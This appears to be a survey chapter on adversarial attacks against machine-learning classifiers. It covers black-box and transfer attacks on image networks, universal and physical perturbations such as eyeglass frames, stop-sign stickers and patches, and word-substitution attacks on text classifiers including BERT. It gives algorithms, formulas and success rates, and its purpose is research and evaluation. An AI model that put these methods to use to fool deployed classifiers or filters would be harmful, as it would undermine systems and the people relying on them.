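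Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) ran a harder test, on photographs, in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*. They altered 100 photographs to fool one of five ImageNet networks and tried them on the other four. Between 61% and 95% caused an error, depending on the pair of networks, with a typical change of about 23 brightness levels per pixel. Targeted attacks almost never transferred, as a second network gave the chosen label to at most 4% of the images.

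The remedy was to attack several networks at once, on the theory that an image which fools many networks will probably fool one more. The attacker minimises

−log( Σᵢ αᵢ pᵢ(t) )

where pᵢ(t) is the probability that network i gives the target label t, and the weights αᵢ add up to 1. If four equally weighted networks give the target 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0, the average is 0.6 and the loss is 0.51. The loss can therefore be fairly low while one network is not fooled at all, and this did happen with some of the images.

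With four networks in the ensemble, the fifth gave the chosen label for 11% to 46% of the images. The three networks in the ResNet family had the highest rates, probably because the ensemble used against each one included the other two. Untargeted attacks made the fifth network misclassify at least 94% of the images, with smaller changes than before.

Liu and colleagues then tested the targeted images, which they had made without querying Clarifai, on that commercial service, whose model, training data and labels they did not know. By their own judgement, 18% of the images made on the ensemble got labels close to the target, compared with 2% of those made on a single network. For a photograph of rose hips altered to be classified as "stupa", a Buddhist monument, Clarifai returned "Buddha", "gold" and "temple".

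### Estimating the gradient

If the target returns scores, the attacker can measure its gradient directly. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *ZOO*, short for zeroth order optimisation, did this one pixel value at a time:

gradient ≈ [ f(x + h·e) − f(x − h·e) ] / 2h

Here f is the attacker's loss, e selects one pixel value and h is a tiny change, 0.0001 in the tests. If the loss is 2.00003 with the value raised by h and 1.99999 with it lowered by h, the gradient is 0.00004/0.0002 = 0.2.

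For f they used Carlini and Wagner's margin objective with log-probabilities in place of logits. The difference between two classes' log-probabilities equals the difference between their logits, so the attacker can compute the same margin without access to the logits.

Estimating gradients this way takes many queries. A colour photograph of 299 by 299 pixels has 268,203 values, so one full gradient takes 536,406 queries, two for each value, and an attack may need hundreds of gradients. To reduce the number of queries, Chen and colleagues updated 128 values at a time and searched for a coarse perturbation of 32 by 32 pixels, which they enlarged to fit the photograph. This made an ImageNet network misclassify 88.9% of 150 photographs, with up to about 384,000 queries each. On MNIST, ZOO produced the chosen label 98.9% of the time, while attacks through a surrogate model succeeded at most 27%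 of the time.

Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, measured random directions instead of single pixels. They added a faint pattern of noise u to the whole image, then subtracted it, and compared the target's probability P in the two cases. Averaging over n patterns gives

gradient ≈ (1/2nσ) Σᵢ uᵢ [ P(x + σuᵢ) − P(x − σuᵢ) ]

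where σ sets the strength of the noise. Patterns that raise the probability a lot get a large weight, and those that lower it count in reverse. An estimate from some tens of patterns is crude, but the attack feeds it to PGD, which uses only the signs and can tolerate many wrong ones. The attack reached a randomly chosen label for 99.2% of ImageNet photographs, with a median of 11,550 queries.

Many services return less than a full list of scores. When a service returns only the top label and its score, the attacker usually cannot see a score for the label they want the image to receive. Ilyas and colleagues therefore started from a photograph that already had that label and gradually moved it towards the original image, keeping the label in the results. When the service returned no score either, they created a substitute score by adding random noise to many copies of the image and counting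 how many kept the label.

They used the second-to-last method to change a photograph of a dog until it looked like one of skiers. Google Cloud Vision still labelled it "dog" with a score of 91%. They did not report the number of queries, but *Making targeted black-box evasion attacks effective and efficient* (2019) gives a figure of about 20,000 for this picture.

### Searching without a gradient

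*Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) introduced the Boundary Attack, which also works from labels alone. It doesn't estimate a gradient. The attacker starts with an image that already gets a wrong label, such as random noise. In each round, the attacker takes a random step sideways, keeping the same distance from the original image, then a small step towards the original. If the label becomes correct, the attacker discards the step. The method resembles Lowd and Meek's attack on spam filters, which began with a message that passed the filter and undid the changes.

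The attack adjusts its step size according to how many sideways steps stay on the side of the boundary where the image is misclassified. At small scales the boundary is nearly flat, so about half of them should. If far fewer do, the steps are too long, and the attack shortens them.

The resulting changes were about as small as those of Carlini and Wagner's attack, and smaller on some networks. The attack needed an average of 1.2 million queries for one ImageNet network, but most of these were spent shrinking a change that was already hard to see. In one example, after about 10,000 queries, the network classified a picture as a Dalmatian that looked to people like an ordinary cat. Defensive distillation made little difference, as expected, because the attack doesn't use the network's probabilities.

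*Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019), which AutoAttack later included, is simpler still. It begins by adding vertical stripes in which each colour is raised or lowered by the full budget ε. It then repeatedly picks a square at random, sets each colour in it to +ε or −ε from its original value, and keeps the change if the margin of the correct label shrinks. If the first squares cover 5% of a picture 224 pixels wide, they are about 50 pixels across. Their area halves on a fixed schedule until they are about 3 pixels across. Squares work well against convolutional networks because these networks process an image in small square patches.

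| Attack | What the attacker sees | Aim | Success | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogate (Papernot and colleagues) | Label | Any error | 89% to 96%, on digits | 800 in all |
| Ensemble (Liu and colleagues) | Nothing | Chosen label | 11% to 46% | None |
| ZOO | All scores | Any error | 88.9% | Up to about 384,000 |
| Random directions (Ilyas and colleagues) | All scores | Chosen label | 99.2% | 11,550 |
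| The same | Top label and its score | Chosen label | 93.6% | 49,624 |
| The same | Top label | Chosen label | 90% | 2.7 million |
| Boundary Attack (Brendel and colleagues) | Top label | Any error | Certain, but the size of the change varies | 1.2 million |
| Square Attack (Andriushchenko and colleagues) | All scores | Any error | Higher than the previous best | 1.8 to 3 times fewer than the previous best |

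Apart from the first row, the targets are ImageNet networks and the query counts are per image. Ilyas and colleagues needed more than 200 times as many queries when the scores were hidden. They quote a price of $2.40 per thousand queries for one commercial service. At that price, 2.7 million queries would cost about $6,500 for a single image, enough to be a real deterrent.

However, it deters only attackers who start without surrogate models. *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* (2022) combines 20 surrogates with a few queries to the target. The attack changed Google Cloud Vision's top label for 91 of 100 photographs, using an average of 2.9 queries per photograph. This was a much easier goal than getting skiers labelled as a "dog", because any new top label counted, presumably even a near-synonym.

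### One perturbation for many images

Lowd and Meek's lists of good words worked on most spam. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, found that photographs have an equivalent, a single faint pattern that changes the label of most pictures. Starting with a blank pattern v, the attacker goes through a set of training photographs:

1. Add v to the next photograph. If the label changes, go on to the one after.
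2. If it doesn't, use DeepFool to find the smallest extra change that would change it.
3. Add that extra change to v.
4. If v now exceeds the budget, bring it back to the nearest pattern within it.

The loop repeats until v works on a large enough share of the set. Each correction can undo earlier ones, and nothing guarantees that a good v exists.

With 10,000 training photographs and a limit of 10 brightness levels out of 255, the search found such a pattern for all six networks. On 50,000 photographs not used in the search, the patterns changed the label for 77.8% to 93.7%, depending on the network. Even 500 training photographs, fewer than one for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, gave a pattern that changed the label on over 30% of new photographs. The patterns also transferred between networks, and one made for VGG-19 changed at least 53% of labels on each of the other five.

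On one network, the universal pattern changed 85% of labels, while a random pattern of the same L2 size changed only 10%. To explain the gap, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues compared the directions of the shortest paths from many photographs to the decision boundary. These were mostly combinations of a small set of shared directions, which is why one pattern can work on many photographs. A random combination of the 100 most common directions changed nearly 38% of labels.

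Training a network on universal patterns gave little protection. After one round of training, a newly found pattern still changed 76.2% of the network's labels, down from 93.7% before training. After a second round, the figure was 80%.

In a universal attack, the attacker does nearly all the work in advance. They can compute the pattern once and give it to people who know nothing about gradients. Universal strings of text later mattered for language models for the same reason.

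### Prints, glasses, road signs and patches

These attacks all assume that the attacker can give the classifier an exact digital file. Kurakin and colleagues printed their altered photographs, photographed the prints with a phone and found that many still fooled the network. Images made with FGSM survived better than those from the iterative method, probably because printing blurs the finer adjustments. *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) repeated the experiment with six images and found that printing destroyed plain FGSM and PGD perturbations. When the attack instead computed its loss from the network's outputs on the photographed prints, accuracy fell to zero in many cases.

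In the physical world, an attacker's changes can be visible as long as nobody finds them suspicious. Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2016), in *Accessorize to a Crime*, printed colourful patterns on eyeglass frames. They searched for patterns that used only printable colours and worked on several photographs of the wearer. In one test, a face recognition network misidentified a male researcher wearing the frames as the actress Milla Jovovich in about 88% of the images.

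The main objection to physical attacks was that cameras move. The prints of Kurakin and colleagues had faced the camera, and *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) notes that they seemed to work only with small variations in distance, angle and light. In *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection in Autonomous Vehicles* (2017), Lu, Sibai and colleagues photographed altered stop signs from a range of positions, and the network classified most of the pictures correctly. They argued that a car would misclassify such a sign only briefly, from a few distances, and would classify it correctly in most other frames.

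That was true of the attacks they tested, but those had been built for a single view. In *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017), Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues averaged the gradient over many simulated viewpoints and used the result to 3D-print a turtle. In 100 photographs of the turtle from different angles, an ImageNet network labelled it "rifle" 82 times, "turtle" twice and something else incorrect 16 times.

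*Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017) answered the objection with tests on a real stop sign. A few black and white stickers, which could pass for graffiti, made a classifier give the attacker's chosen label in every laboratory image and in 84.8% of video frames from a moving vehicle.

The critics' second point, made in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017), was that the altered signs did not yet fool standard object detectors. A classifier receives a picture already cropped to the sign, while a car must first find the sign, using a detector that examines many overlapping regions. In *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (2018), members of the group behind the stickers attacked a detector directly. Outdoors, the detector missed a stop sign covered by their poster in 72.5% of frames and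 one with stickers in 63.5%. These rates are high for single frames, but a car that combines many frames with a map would be harder to fool.

Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, didn't try to hide the change to the image. Their attack alters only the pixels inside a small area, but can alter them by any amount. The search averages over many photographs and over the patch's position, size and rotation. This makes the patch universal as well as physical, so the attacker doesn't need to know what else will be in the picture. In one test, a network was 97% confident that a photograph showed a banana. After the researchers put a printed sticker next to the fruit, the network was 99% confident that it showed a toaster.

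Speech recognition was also vulnerable. Carlini, Mishra and colleagues (2016), in *Hidden Voice Commands*, made sounds that people heard as noise but phones recognised as commands. In 2018, Carlini and Wagner altered recordings so that a speech recogniser transcribed them as any phrase the attacker chose, while the audio remained over 99.9% similar to the original. The attack worked only when the recogniser received the recordings as files, and failed when they were played through a loudspeaker.

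### Why attacks transfer

Goodfellow and colleagues had suggested that attacks transfer because different networks have similar gradients. On photographs, Liu and colleagues found that the gradients of different networks were almost at right angles to each other. This is weaker evidence against the suggestion than it seems, because two random directions in a space of 150,000 pixel values typically have a cosine of about 0.003. A cosine of 0.02 would be close to a right angle but still far from chance. Liu and colleagues also found that the networks' boundaries lay in similar places around an example image. This fits the success of transfer better than the gradients do, but it doesn't explain why the boundaries agree.

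Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed that different networks agree because of the data. For two classes, with y = +1 or −1, a feature is any function f that turns an image into a number. It is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the label, so that the average of y·f(x) is positive. It is robust if the average of y·f(x + δ) stays positive even when an attacker picks the worst δ within the budget for each image. Some features are useful but not robust. For example, a faint texture might be common in cat pictures but easy to erase. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so a network will use such features, and another network trained on similar data will tend to learn the same ones.

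To test this, they altered every CIFAR-10 training picture slightly so that a network gave it the next class in the list, then changed its label to that class. To a person, every new label was wrong. They trained a new network on these pictures and tested it on ordinary pictures with correct labels. It was right 43.7% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. The visible content can't have helped, because a network that learned from it would always give the class after the correct one. The new network must have learned something from the perturbations that was useful on real pictures.

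They also found that, among several network designs, transferred attacks most often fooled those that learned most from such relabelled pictures.

The online journal *Distill* published a set of replies the same year. Preetum Nakkiran built adversarial examples that fooled one network but did not transfer to others. A network trained on these, relabelled in the same way, did no better than chance on ordinary pictures, so at least some adversarial examples are bugs. Eric Wallace showed that a network can learn from unperturbed pictures with wrong labels, if those labels are another network's mistakes. Wallace sees the relabelling experiment as a form of distillation, in which the labels pass on what the first network has learned.

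Nakkiran's result is only a limited challenge to the theory, because the examples that carried no useful features were exactly the ones that did not transfer, as the theory predicts. The theory therefore seems to explain transfer well, but not to explain fully why adversarial examples exist. Wallace's objection is harder to dismiss, because it raises the possibility that the experiment's results can be explained without fragile features.

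Transfer rates are also less certain than the literature suggests. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, compared more than a hundred transfer attacks under the same conditions. With ε = 16/255, the plain iterative attack fooled its own surrogate on 99.6% of images, two other convolutional networks on about 35%, and a vision transformer, which has a very different design, on 7.5%. Shared training data alone would not explain this gap, so a network's design must also affect which features it learns.

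Adding momentum, which carries part of each earlier gradient into the next step, raised the average success rate over 13 models and defences from 27.7% to 38.3%, and a more recent method, GRA, reached 67.9%. But several attacks newer than the momentum method did worse than it, including one at 32.3%. Wang and colleagues suspect that some earlier papers did not compare their attacks fairly with existing ones.

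## Attacks on text classifiers, 2016 to 2020

Attacks on images can make changes too small to notice, such as making a pixel one brightness level lighter, but words can't be changed in such small steps. From 2016, researchers attacking networks that classify film reviews, sort news or answer questions therefore needed a different way to search for changes and a different definition of a small change.

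### Why image attacks don't carry over to words

A network can't calculate with words directly, so it first converts each word to a *word vector*, a list of numbers that represents it. Words used in similar contexts usually have similar vectors. An attacker can compute the gradient of the loss with respect to these numbers and take a step along it, as FGSM does with pixels. Suppose "dull" has the vector (0.2, 0.5) and "boring" has (0.3, 0.9), and a small step moves "dull" to (0.3, 0.4). No word has that vector, and rounding to the nearest word gives "dull" again. Reaching "boring" takes a larger step, and the gradient may not accurately predict how the loss changes over that distance.

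Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, pointed out a second problem, which is that readers can see every changed word. Replacing all the words in a sentence with near neighbours usually produces nonsense, and changing even one word can reverse the meaning. If an attacker changes "a good film" to "a bad film", the classifier is right to change its answer.

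Counting the changed words, as the L0 norm does, is therefore not enough. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) sorted the requirements that attacks had been designed to meet into four kinds and illustrated them with Shakespeare's line "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?"

- **Meaning:** "a winter's day" breaks this one.
- **Grammar:** "Shall I compares thee" breaks this one.
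- **Overlap:** the new text has to share most of its characters or words with the old, which rules out heavy misspelling.
- **Non-suspicion:** "Am I gonna compare thee" keeps the meaning, but a reader may suspect that someone has altered it.

Not every attack needs all four. Most attacks edited the text itself, but Zhao, Dua and Singh (2017), in *Generating Natural Adversarial Examples*, instead searched a continuous space from which a generator network produces whole sentences.

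### Choosing words by the sign of the gradient

In *Crafting Adversarial Input Sequences for Recurrent Neural Networks* (2016), Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues attacked a recurrent network that labels film reviews positive or negative. They adapted the derivatives used in JSMA, their method for attacking image classifiers by changing a few pixels at a time. A recurrent network reads one word at a time and feeds its state back in at each step. To compute gradients through this loop, they treated it as a chain of copies of the network, one for each word.

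For each word, the attack uses the derivatives to find whether raising or lowering each of the 128 numbers in the word's vector would reduce the current label's score. It then picks the word from a 10,000-word dictionary whose vector differs from the original in the directions that most closely match those changes. It replaces words one at a time this way until the label changes.

The attack fooled the network on all 2,000 reviews by changing an average of about 9 of 71 words. But the network had been trained on those reviews, and it classified only 78% of new ones correctly even without an attack. The altered reviews also read badly. For example, "I wouldn't rent this one even on dollar rental night" became "Excellent wouldn't rent this one even on dollar rental night". Papernot and colleagues left fixing the grammar to future work.

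### Adding a sentence instead of changing one

In *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, Jia and Liang (2017) attacked networks that answered questions about Wikipedia paragraphs by picking out a phrase. They added a sentence to the end of a paragraph without changing the original text. One paragraph says that John Elway was 38 when he played in Super Bowl XXXIII, and the question asks which quarterback was 38 in that game. After the researchers added "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV", the network answered "Jeff Dean".

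Their main attack builds such sentences in four steps:

1. Change names, numbers and adjectives in the question, so that a statement based on it can't answer the real one. "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?" becomes a question about NBC and foreign distribution.
2. Take a fake answer of the right type from a fixed list, such as "Central Park".
3. Combine the two into a statement using about 50 rules: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
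4. Have people correct the grammar and discard any sentence that does answer the real question.

This gives up to five versions. The attack tries each one on the network and keeps the one that leads to the worst answer. A second attack ignores grammar and searches for a sequence of ten words, trying common words and words from the question in each position. The table shows the average F1 score for four networks. F1 measures how closely the wording of the network's answer matches the correct answer, and a perfect match scores 100.

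| Added text | What the attacker sees | F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 75.7 |
| One approved sentence, picked at random | Nothing | 43 |
| The worst of up to five approved sentences | Answers | 31.3 |
| Ten common words | Probabilities | 46.1 |
| Ten words, some from the question | Probabilities | 6.7 |

Across sixteen published systems, the sentence attack lowered the average score from 75.4 to 36.4. Adding one random sentence lowered human scores only from 92.6 to 89.2. The wrong answer came from the added sentence in 96.6% of the systems' failures, compared with 27.3% of human failures.

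Image attacks work because classifiers are too sensitive to meaningless changes. Jia and Liang describe the opposite weakness in these networks, which were too stable and treated a sentence about NBC as if it were about ABC.

Retraining one network on such sentences raised its score under attack from 34.8 to 70.4. When Jia and Liang then moved the added sentence to the start of the paragraph and used a different list of fake answers, the score fell to 39.2, barely above the original network's 34.3. The retrained network had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence and the old fake answers.

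### HotFlip

*HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) introduced a better way to use gradients on text. It uses the gradient to score all the possible replacements, instead of taking a gradient step and then looking for a nearby word. Daniel Lowd, who had attacked spam filters in 2005, was a co-author.

Their main target read text character by character. Such a network receives each character as a list with one entry for every character in the alphabet, which is 1 for the character that is there and 0 for the rest. Swapping character a for character b lowers one entry from 1 to 0 and raises another from 0 to 1. The gradient gives the effect of each entry on the loss J, so for position i

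change in loss ≈ ∂J/∂xᵢ⁽ᵇ⁾ − ∂J/∂xᵢ⁽ᵃ⁾

Suppose a position holds "d", and the gradient there is 0.2 for "d", 0.6 for "t" and 1.5 for "P". Changing "d" to "t" should raise the loss by about 0.4, and changing it to "P" by about 1.3. One gradient gives these estimates for every position and every character. A text of 200 characters with an alphabet of 70 has 13,800 possible swaps, and without the gradient, each would need its own run of the network.

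The same calculation works for words. If g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the word vector at some position, replacing a word with vector e_a by one with vector e_b changes the loss by about g·(e_b − e_a). An attack can use this estimate to rank existing words as replacements, so it doesn't have to follow the gradient to a point that may not correspond to any word. GCG, a 2023 attack on chatbots, uses the same estimate.

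The gradient gives only an estimate of a swap's effect, because it describes small changes and a swap is a large one. Swaps also affect each other. HotFlip therefore uses a *beam search*, which keeps the ten most promising altered texts at each stage, recomputes the gradient for each and extends them by one more change.

HotFlip needed to change an average of 4.2% of the characters to fool a news classifier, within a limit of 10%. In one example, changing "mood" to "mooP" switched the classifier's label for a story about Soweto from "World" to "Sci/Tech", with 95% confidence. People sorted the altered stories almost as accurately as the originals (85.7% compared with 87.5%). Training the classifier on HotFlip's character swaps lowered the attack's success rate from 98% to 69%, while training on random swaps lowered it only to 96%.

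*A Geometry-Inspired Attack for Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2020) notes that misspellings usually aren't real words, so readers notice them and a spell checker can correct them. HotFlip required its swaps to produce non-words, because a swap that produces another real word is more likely to change the meaning.

Ebrahimi and colleagues also tried swapping whole words to fool a film review classifier. They allowed only one or two swaps per review, between words with the same part of speech and similar vectors. They found 41 adversarial examples, or 2% of the reviews the classifier had labelled correctly, and concluded that word swaps posed less of a threat. Within two years, papers on other word-level attacks reported success rates above 95%.

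### A genetic algorithm

The attack by Alzantot and colleagues was one of these. It needs no gradient, only the classifier's scores. To change a sentence, it picks a word at random, favouring words with many synonyms, and then:

1. finds up to eight words with nearby vectors;
2. keeps the four that fit best between the surrounding words, according to a language model;
3. uses the one that most raises the score of the wrong label.

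For step 1, Alzantot and colleagues used word vectors that had gone through *counter-fitting*, which moves synonyms closer together and opposites further apart. Ordinary word vectors would be a poor choice because "good" and "bad" occur in similar contexts and so have similar vectors.

The attack makes 60 altered versions of the text, each with one change. If none of them fools the classifier, it creates a new generation from pairs of versions, favouring those with a high score for the wrong label. A child takes each word at random from one of its two parents. For example, "a horrific film with a weak plot" and "a terrible film with a feeble plot" might produce "a horrific film with a feeble plot". The child then gets one more change. The best version passes to the next generation unchanged, and the attack stops if it hasn't succeeded after 20 generations.

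On film reviews, the attack fooled the classifier 97% of the time and changed 14.7% of the words. Making the same kinds of changes one after another, without breeding, succeeded 52% of the time. The attack also worked on 70% of examples in *textual entailment*, where a network judges whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. These sentences average nine words, so the attack has fewer words to change.

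Twenty volunteers read 100 of the altered reviews, and 92.3% of their answers matched the original label. They also rated how much each review differed from the original on a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very different). The average was 2.23, close to the middle of the scale, though Alzantot and colleagues call the difference small.

Genetic search is still in use. In *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text*, Singh, Brownlee and Elawady (2026) propose a version that draws its replacement words from a different set of word vectors.

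### TextFooler

Genetic search tries many combinations, so it needs thousands of queries. In *Is BERT Really Robust?*, Jin et al. (2019) introduced TextFooler, a simpler attack that first ranks words by importance, then replaces them in that order. Like genetic search, it uses only the classifier's scores.

In a made-up example, a classifier gives the review "A charming film with a clever script" a score of 0.95 for "positive". TextFooler first deletes each word in turn and measures how far the score drops.

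| Deleted word | Score without it | Drop |
|---|---|---|
| charming | 0.70 | 0.25 |
| clever | 0.82 | 0.13 |
| script | 0.93 | 0.02 |
| film | 0.94 | 0.01 |

If deleting a word changes the label, TextFooler adds the rise in the new label's score to the drop in the original label's score. It ignores common words such as "a" and "with" because replacing them tends to ruin the grammar.

It then starts with "charming" and looks up the 50 words with the closest counter-fitted vectors, as long as the cosine similarity is above 0.7. It removes candidates that are a different part of speech. It puts each of the others into the review and uses a second network, the Universal Sentence Encoder, to measure how similar the new review is to the old one. Only those above a threshold go to the classifier. With a threshold of 0.8, the candidates might look like this:

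| Word | Candidate | Similarity of the review | Score for "positive" |
|---|---|---|---|
| charming | charm | Removed, a noun | |
| charming | seductive | 0.74, removed | |
| charming | delightful | 0.97 | 0.91 |
| charming | enchanting | 0.94 | 0.66 |
| clever | smart | 0.93 | 0.57 |
| clever | ingenious | 0.92 | 0.41 |
| clever | crafty | 0.87 | 0.33 |

No replacement for "charming" brings the score below 0.5, so TextFooler picks "enchanting", which lowers the score most, and moves on to "clever". Both "ingenious" and "crafty" change the label. When several candidates change the label, TextFooler picks the one that keeps the review most similar to the original, in this case "ingenious". The result is "A enchanting film with a ingenious script", which the classifier labels negative. The attack takes 13 queries: one for the original, seven for the deletions and five for the candidates. It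 leaves two grammatical errors because TextFooler doesn't correct the articles.

The main target was BERT, a Google language model that learns by filling in missing words. Developers then train it further for a particular task. In 2019 it was among the best text classifiers.

| Data | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Words changed | Average length | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, single sentences | 86.0% | 11.5% | 16.7% | 20 words | 166 |
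| Film reviews, full length | 90.9% | 13.6% | 6.1% | 215 words | 1,134 |
| Yelp reviews | 97.0% | 6.6% | 13.9% | 152 words | 827 |
| News topics | 94.2% | 12.5% | 22.0% | 43 words | 357 |
| Fake news | 97.8% | 19.3% | 11.7% | 885 words | 4,403 |
| Entailment | 89.4% | 4.0% | 18.5% | 8 words | 60 |

Older networks did worse, and one misclassified every full-length film review. The ranking step is essential. When Jin and colleagues changed the same share of words, chosen at random, BERT kept 68.3% accuracy on single-sentence reviews.

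The adversarial texts transferred between networks less well than adversarial photographs did. Given full-length reviews that had fooled one network, two others still classified 75% to 90% of them correctly. For entailment examples, the range was 49% to 68%.

Human judges gave the altered film reviews 4.01 out of 5 for grammar, compared with 4.22 for the originals. Their labels for the altered and original reviews agreed 92% of the time. The average score for similarity of meaning was 0.91, where 1 meant "similar", 0.5 "ambiguous" and 0 "dissimilar". These figures come from 100 sentences and two judges per task.

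Some services return only a label, so the attacker can't measure a drop in the score. *Generating Natural Language Attacks in a Hard Label Black Box Setting* (2020) uses an approach similar to the Boundary Attack on images. The attack replaces up to 30% of the words with random synonyms until the label changes. It then restores original words, starting with those that bring the text closest to the original, as long as the label stays wrong. A genetic algorithm then improves the result.

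### Substitutes from a language model

TextFooler looks up synonyms without regard to the sentence. *BAE* (Garg and Ramakrishnan, 2020) gives the example "The restaurant service was poor", where a synonym lookup might replace "poor" with "broke", while a language model would suggest something like "terrible". Two attacks from 2020 therefore used BERT to choose the replacements.

BAE ("BERT-based adversarial examples") masks an important word and uses BERT to predict a replacement. The replacement fits the sentence but can change its meaning, because BERT predicts it without access to the original word. In "the food was good", BERT may well replace "good" with "bad". BAE therefore discards replacements with the opposite meaning when it attacks sentiment classifiers, and it applies a part-of-speech filter and a sentence similarity threshold like TextFooler's. It can also insert new words next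 to important ones.

BERT-Attack, which Li, Ma and colleagues published at about the same time (2020), leaves the word being replaced visible while BERT proposes alternatives. If "cat" were hidden in "I like the cat", BERT could just as well propose "dog", whereas leaving it visible steers BERT towards words close in meaning to "cat". BERT also needs only one pass over the text to propose candidates for every position.

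On full-length film reviews, BERT-Attack reduced accuracy to 11.4%, compared with 13.6% for TextFooler. It also changed fewer words (4.4% compared with 6.1%) and made fewer than half as many queries. BERT-Attack took 16 seconds per review, TextFooler took 42 seconds, and the genetic algorithm took 43 minutes.

The evidence for BAE is more mixed. When it only replaced words, it did worse than TextFooler against BERT on six of seven datasets, although Garg and Ramakrishnan describe TextFooler as just "sometimes" stronger. The versions that could both replace and insert words beat TextFooler on all seven. BAE's text also read better. On one dataset, people rated the original texts 4.26 out of 5 for naturalness, compared with 3.91 for BAE's replacements and 3.17 for TextFooler's.

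Inserting words as well raised scores on the automatic similarity measure, but people found the results less natural and identified the original sentiment less often. An attack that relies on this measure may therefore fail to preserve the text's meaning.

### Splitting attacks into parts

By 2020 there were many attacks on text, each with its own code, data and target. *TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020), a software library, rebuilt sixteen of them from interchangeable parts. Each attack has a goal, a transformation that proposes changes, constraints that reject some of those changes, and a search method that decides which to try. The five attacks below all have the same goal, which is to make the classifier output any wrong label.

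| Attack | Proposed changes | Main constraints | Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotFlip, on words | Any word, ranked by gradient | Word similarity, part of speech, two words at most | Beam search |
| Genetic algorithm | Counter-fitted synonyms | Word similarity, fit with nearby words, share of words changed | Genetic |
| TextFooler | Counter-fitted synonyms | Word and sentence similarity, part of speech | Most important word first |
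| BERT-Attack | BERT's suggestions, word visible | Sentence similarity, share of words changed | Most important word first |
| BAE | BERT's suggestions, word hidden | Sentence similarity, part of speech | Most important word first |

This lets researchers change one part and keep the rest. A new attack may succeed more often than an old one because it searches better or because its constraints are looser, and it was often impossible to tell which from the original papers.

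### Did the altered texts still mean the same?

With this library, Morris and colleagues tested whether the genetic algorithm and TextFooler met their designers' standards. They asked ten people per example whether the changes preserved the meaning, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and proposed a minimum average of 4. TextFooler averaged 3.28 and the genetic algorithm 2.70. One of TextFooler's successful attacks changed "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike".

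A grammar checker detected more errors in the altered text than in the original for 50% of TextFooler's texts and 32% of the genetic algorithm's. People judging whether sentences were real or computer-altered were right 69.2% of the time on a mix of originals and TextFooler's sentences, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

Earlier human studies had been more favourable, partly because they asked whether two texts were "similar". People tend to say yes if most of the words are the same, even when one changed word reverses the meaning. *Elephant in the Room* (2020), a separate evaluation, also found that most attacks fooled classifiers but often produced unnatural language and didn't properly preserve the original label.

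Attack designers had seen signs of this themselves. Jin and colleagues noted that changing "a kid is running" to "a girl is running" can change the correct answer in an entailment task. In tests of BERT-Attack, people's accuracy on entailment fell from 90% on the original text to 70% on the altered text, which Li and colleagues attribute to the words that the sentence pairs share. Even so, if people can no longer find the original answer, it's hard to count the network's different answer as an error.

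Morris and colleagues then gave TextFooler stricter constraints. They raised the minimum similarity between a word and its replacement to 0.9 and between the original and altered sentences to 0.98, levels at which people generally agreed that the meaning stayed the same. They also rejected any change that the grammar checker flagged.

| Data | Success, original constraints | Success, strict constraints | Meaning rating before | Meaning rating after |
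|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, full length | 85.0% | 13.9% | 3.41 | 4.06 |
| Yelp reviews | 93.2% | 5.3% | 3.05 | 3.94 |
| Film reviews, single sentences | 86.6% | 10.6% | 3.37 | 4.18 |
| Entailment (SNLI) | 94.5% | 7.2% | | |
| Entailment (MultiNLI) | 95.1% | 14.8% | | |

The limit on word similarity caused most of the drop in attack success. Removing it brought success back up to between 53% and 87%, while removing the grammar check added about one percentage point. These results are consistent with HotFlip's 2% success rate in 2017, which was also achieved under strict rules.

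The comparison between attacks changed too. Jin and colleagues had reported that TextFooler succeeded more often than the genetic algorithm on entailment, at 95.8% compared with 70.0%. When both attacks used TextFooler's constraints on single-sentence reviews, the genetic algorithm did slightly better, at 95.0% compared with 91.1%. Under the strict constraints, the genetic algorithm succeeded 12.0% of the time and TextFooler's greedy search 10.6%. TextFooler's main advantage was speed, as it needed 77 queries and the genetic algorithm needed over 3,000.

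Studies also disagreed about whether adversarial training helped. Alzantot and colleagues found no benefit, while Jin and colleagues found that it raised BERT's accuracy under attack from 11.5% to 18.7%. Morris and colleagues trained five networks on each set of data and found no significant change. Their results varied so much between networks that chance could explain the gain Jin and colleagues reported from a single network. All three studies had added a fixed set of altered texts to the training data. *TextAttack* instead regenerated the texts against the current network at intervals, which is closer to PGD training. Accuracy under the TextFooler attack then rose from 2% to 30%, but accuracy on ordinary text fell from 77% to 62%.

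Morris and colleagues concluded that language classifiers are "relatively robust" to synonym attacks that preserve meaning and grammar. This conclusion is reasonable for the attacks they tested, but a fixed similarity threshold rejects some good synonyms, and synonyms are only one kind of paraphrase. Some attacks still succeeded under the strict rules. For example, BERT labelled "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd" negative, but positive when "film" became "films".

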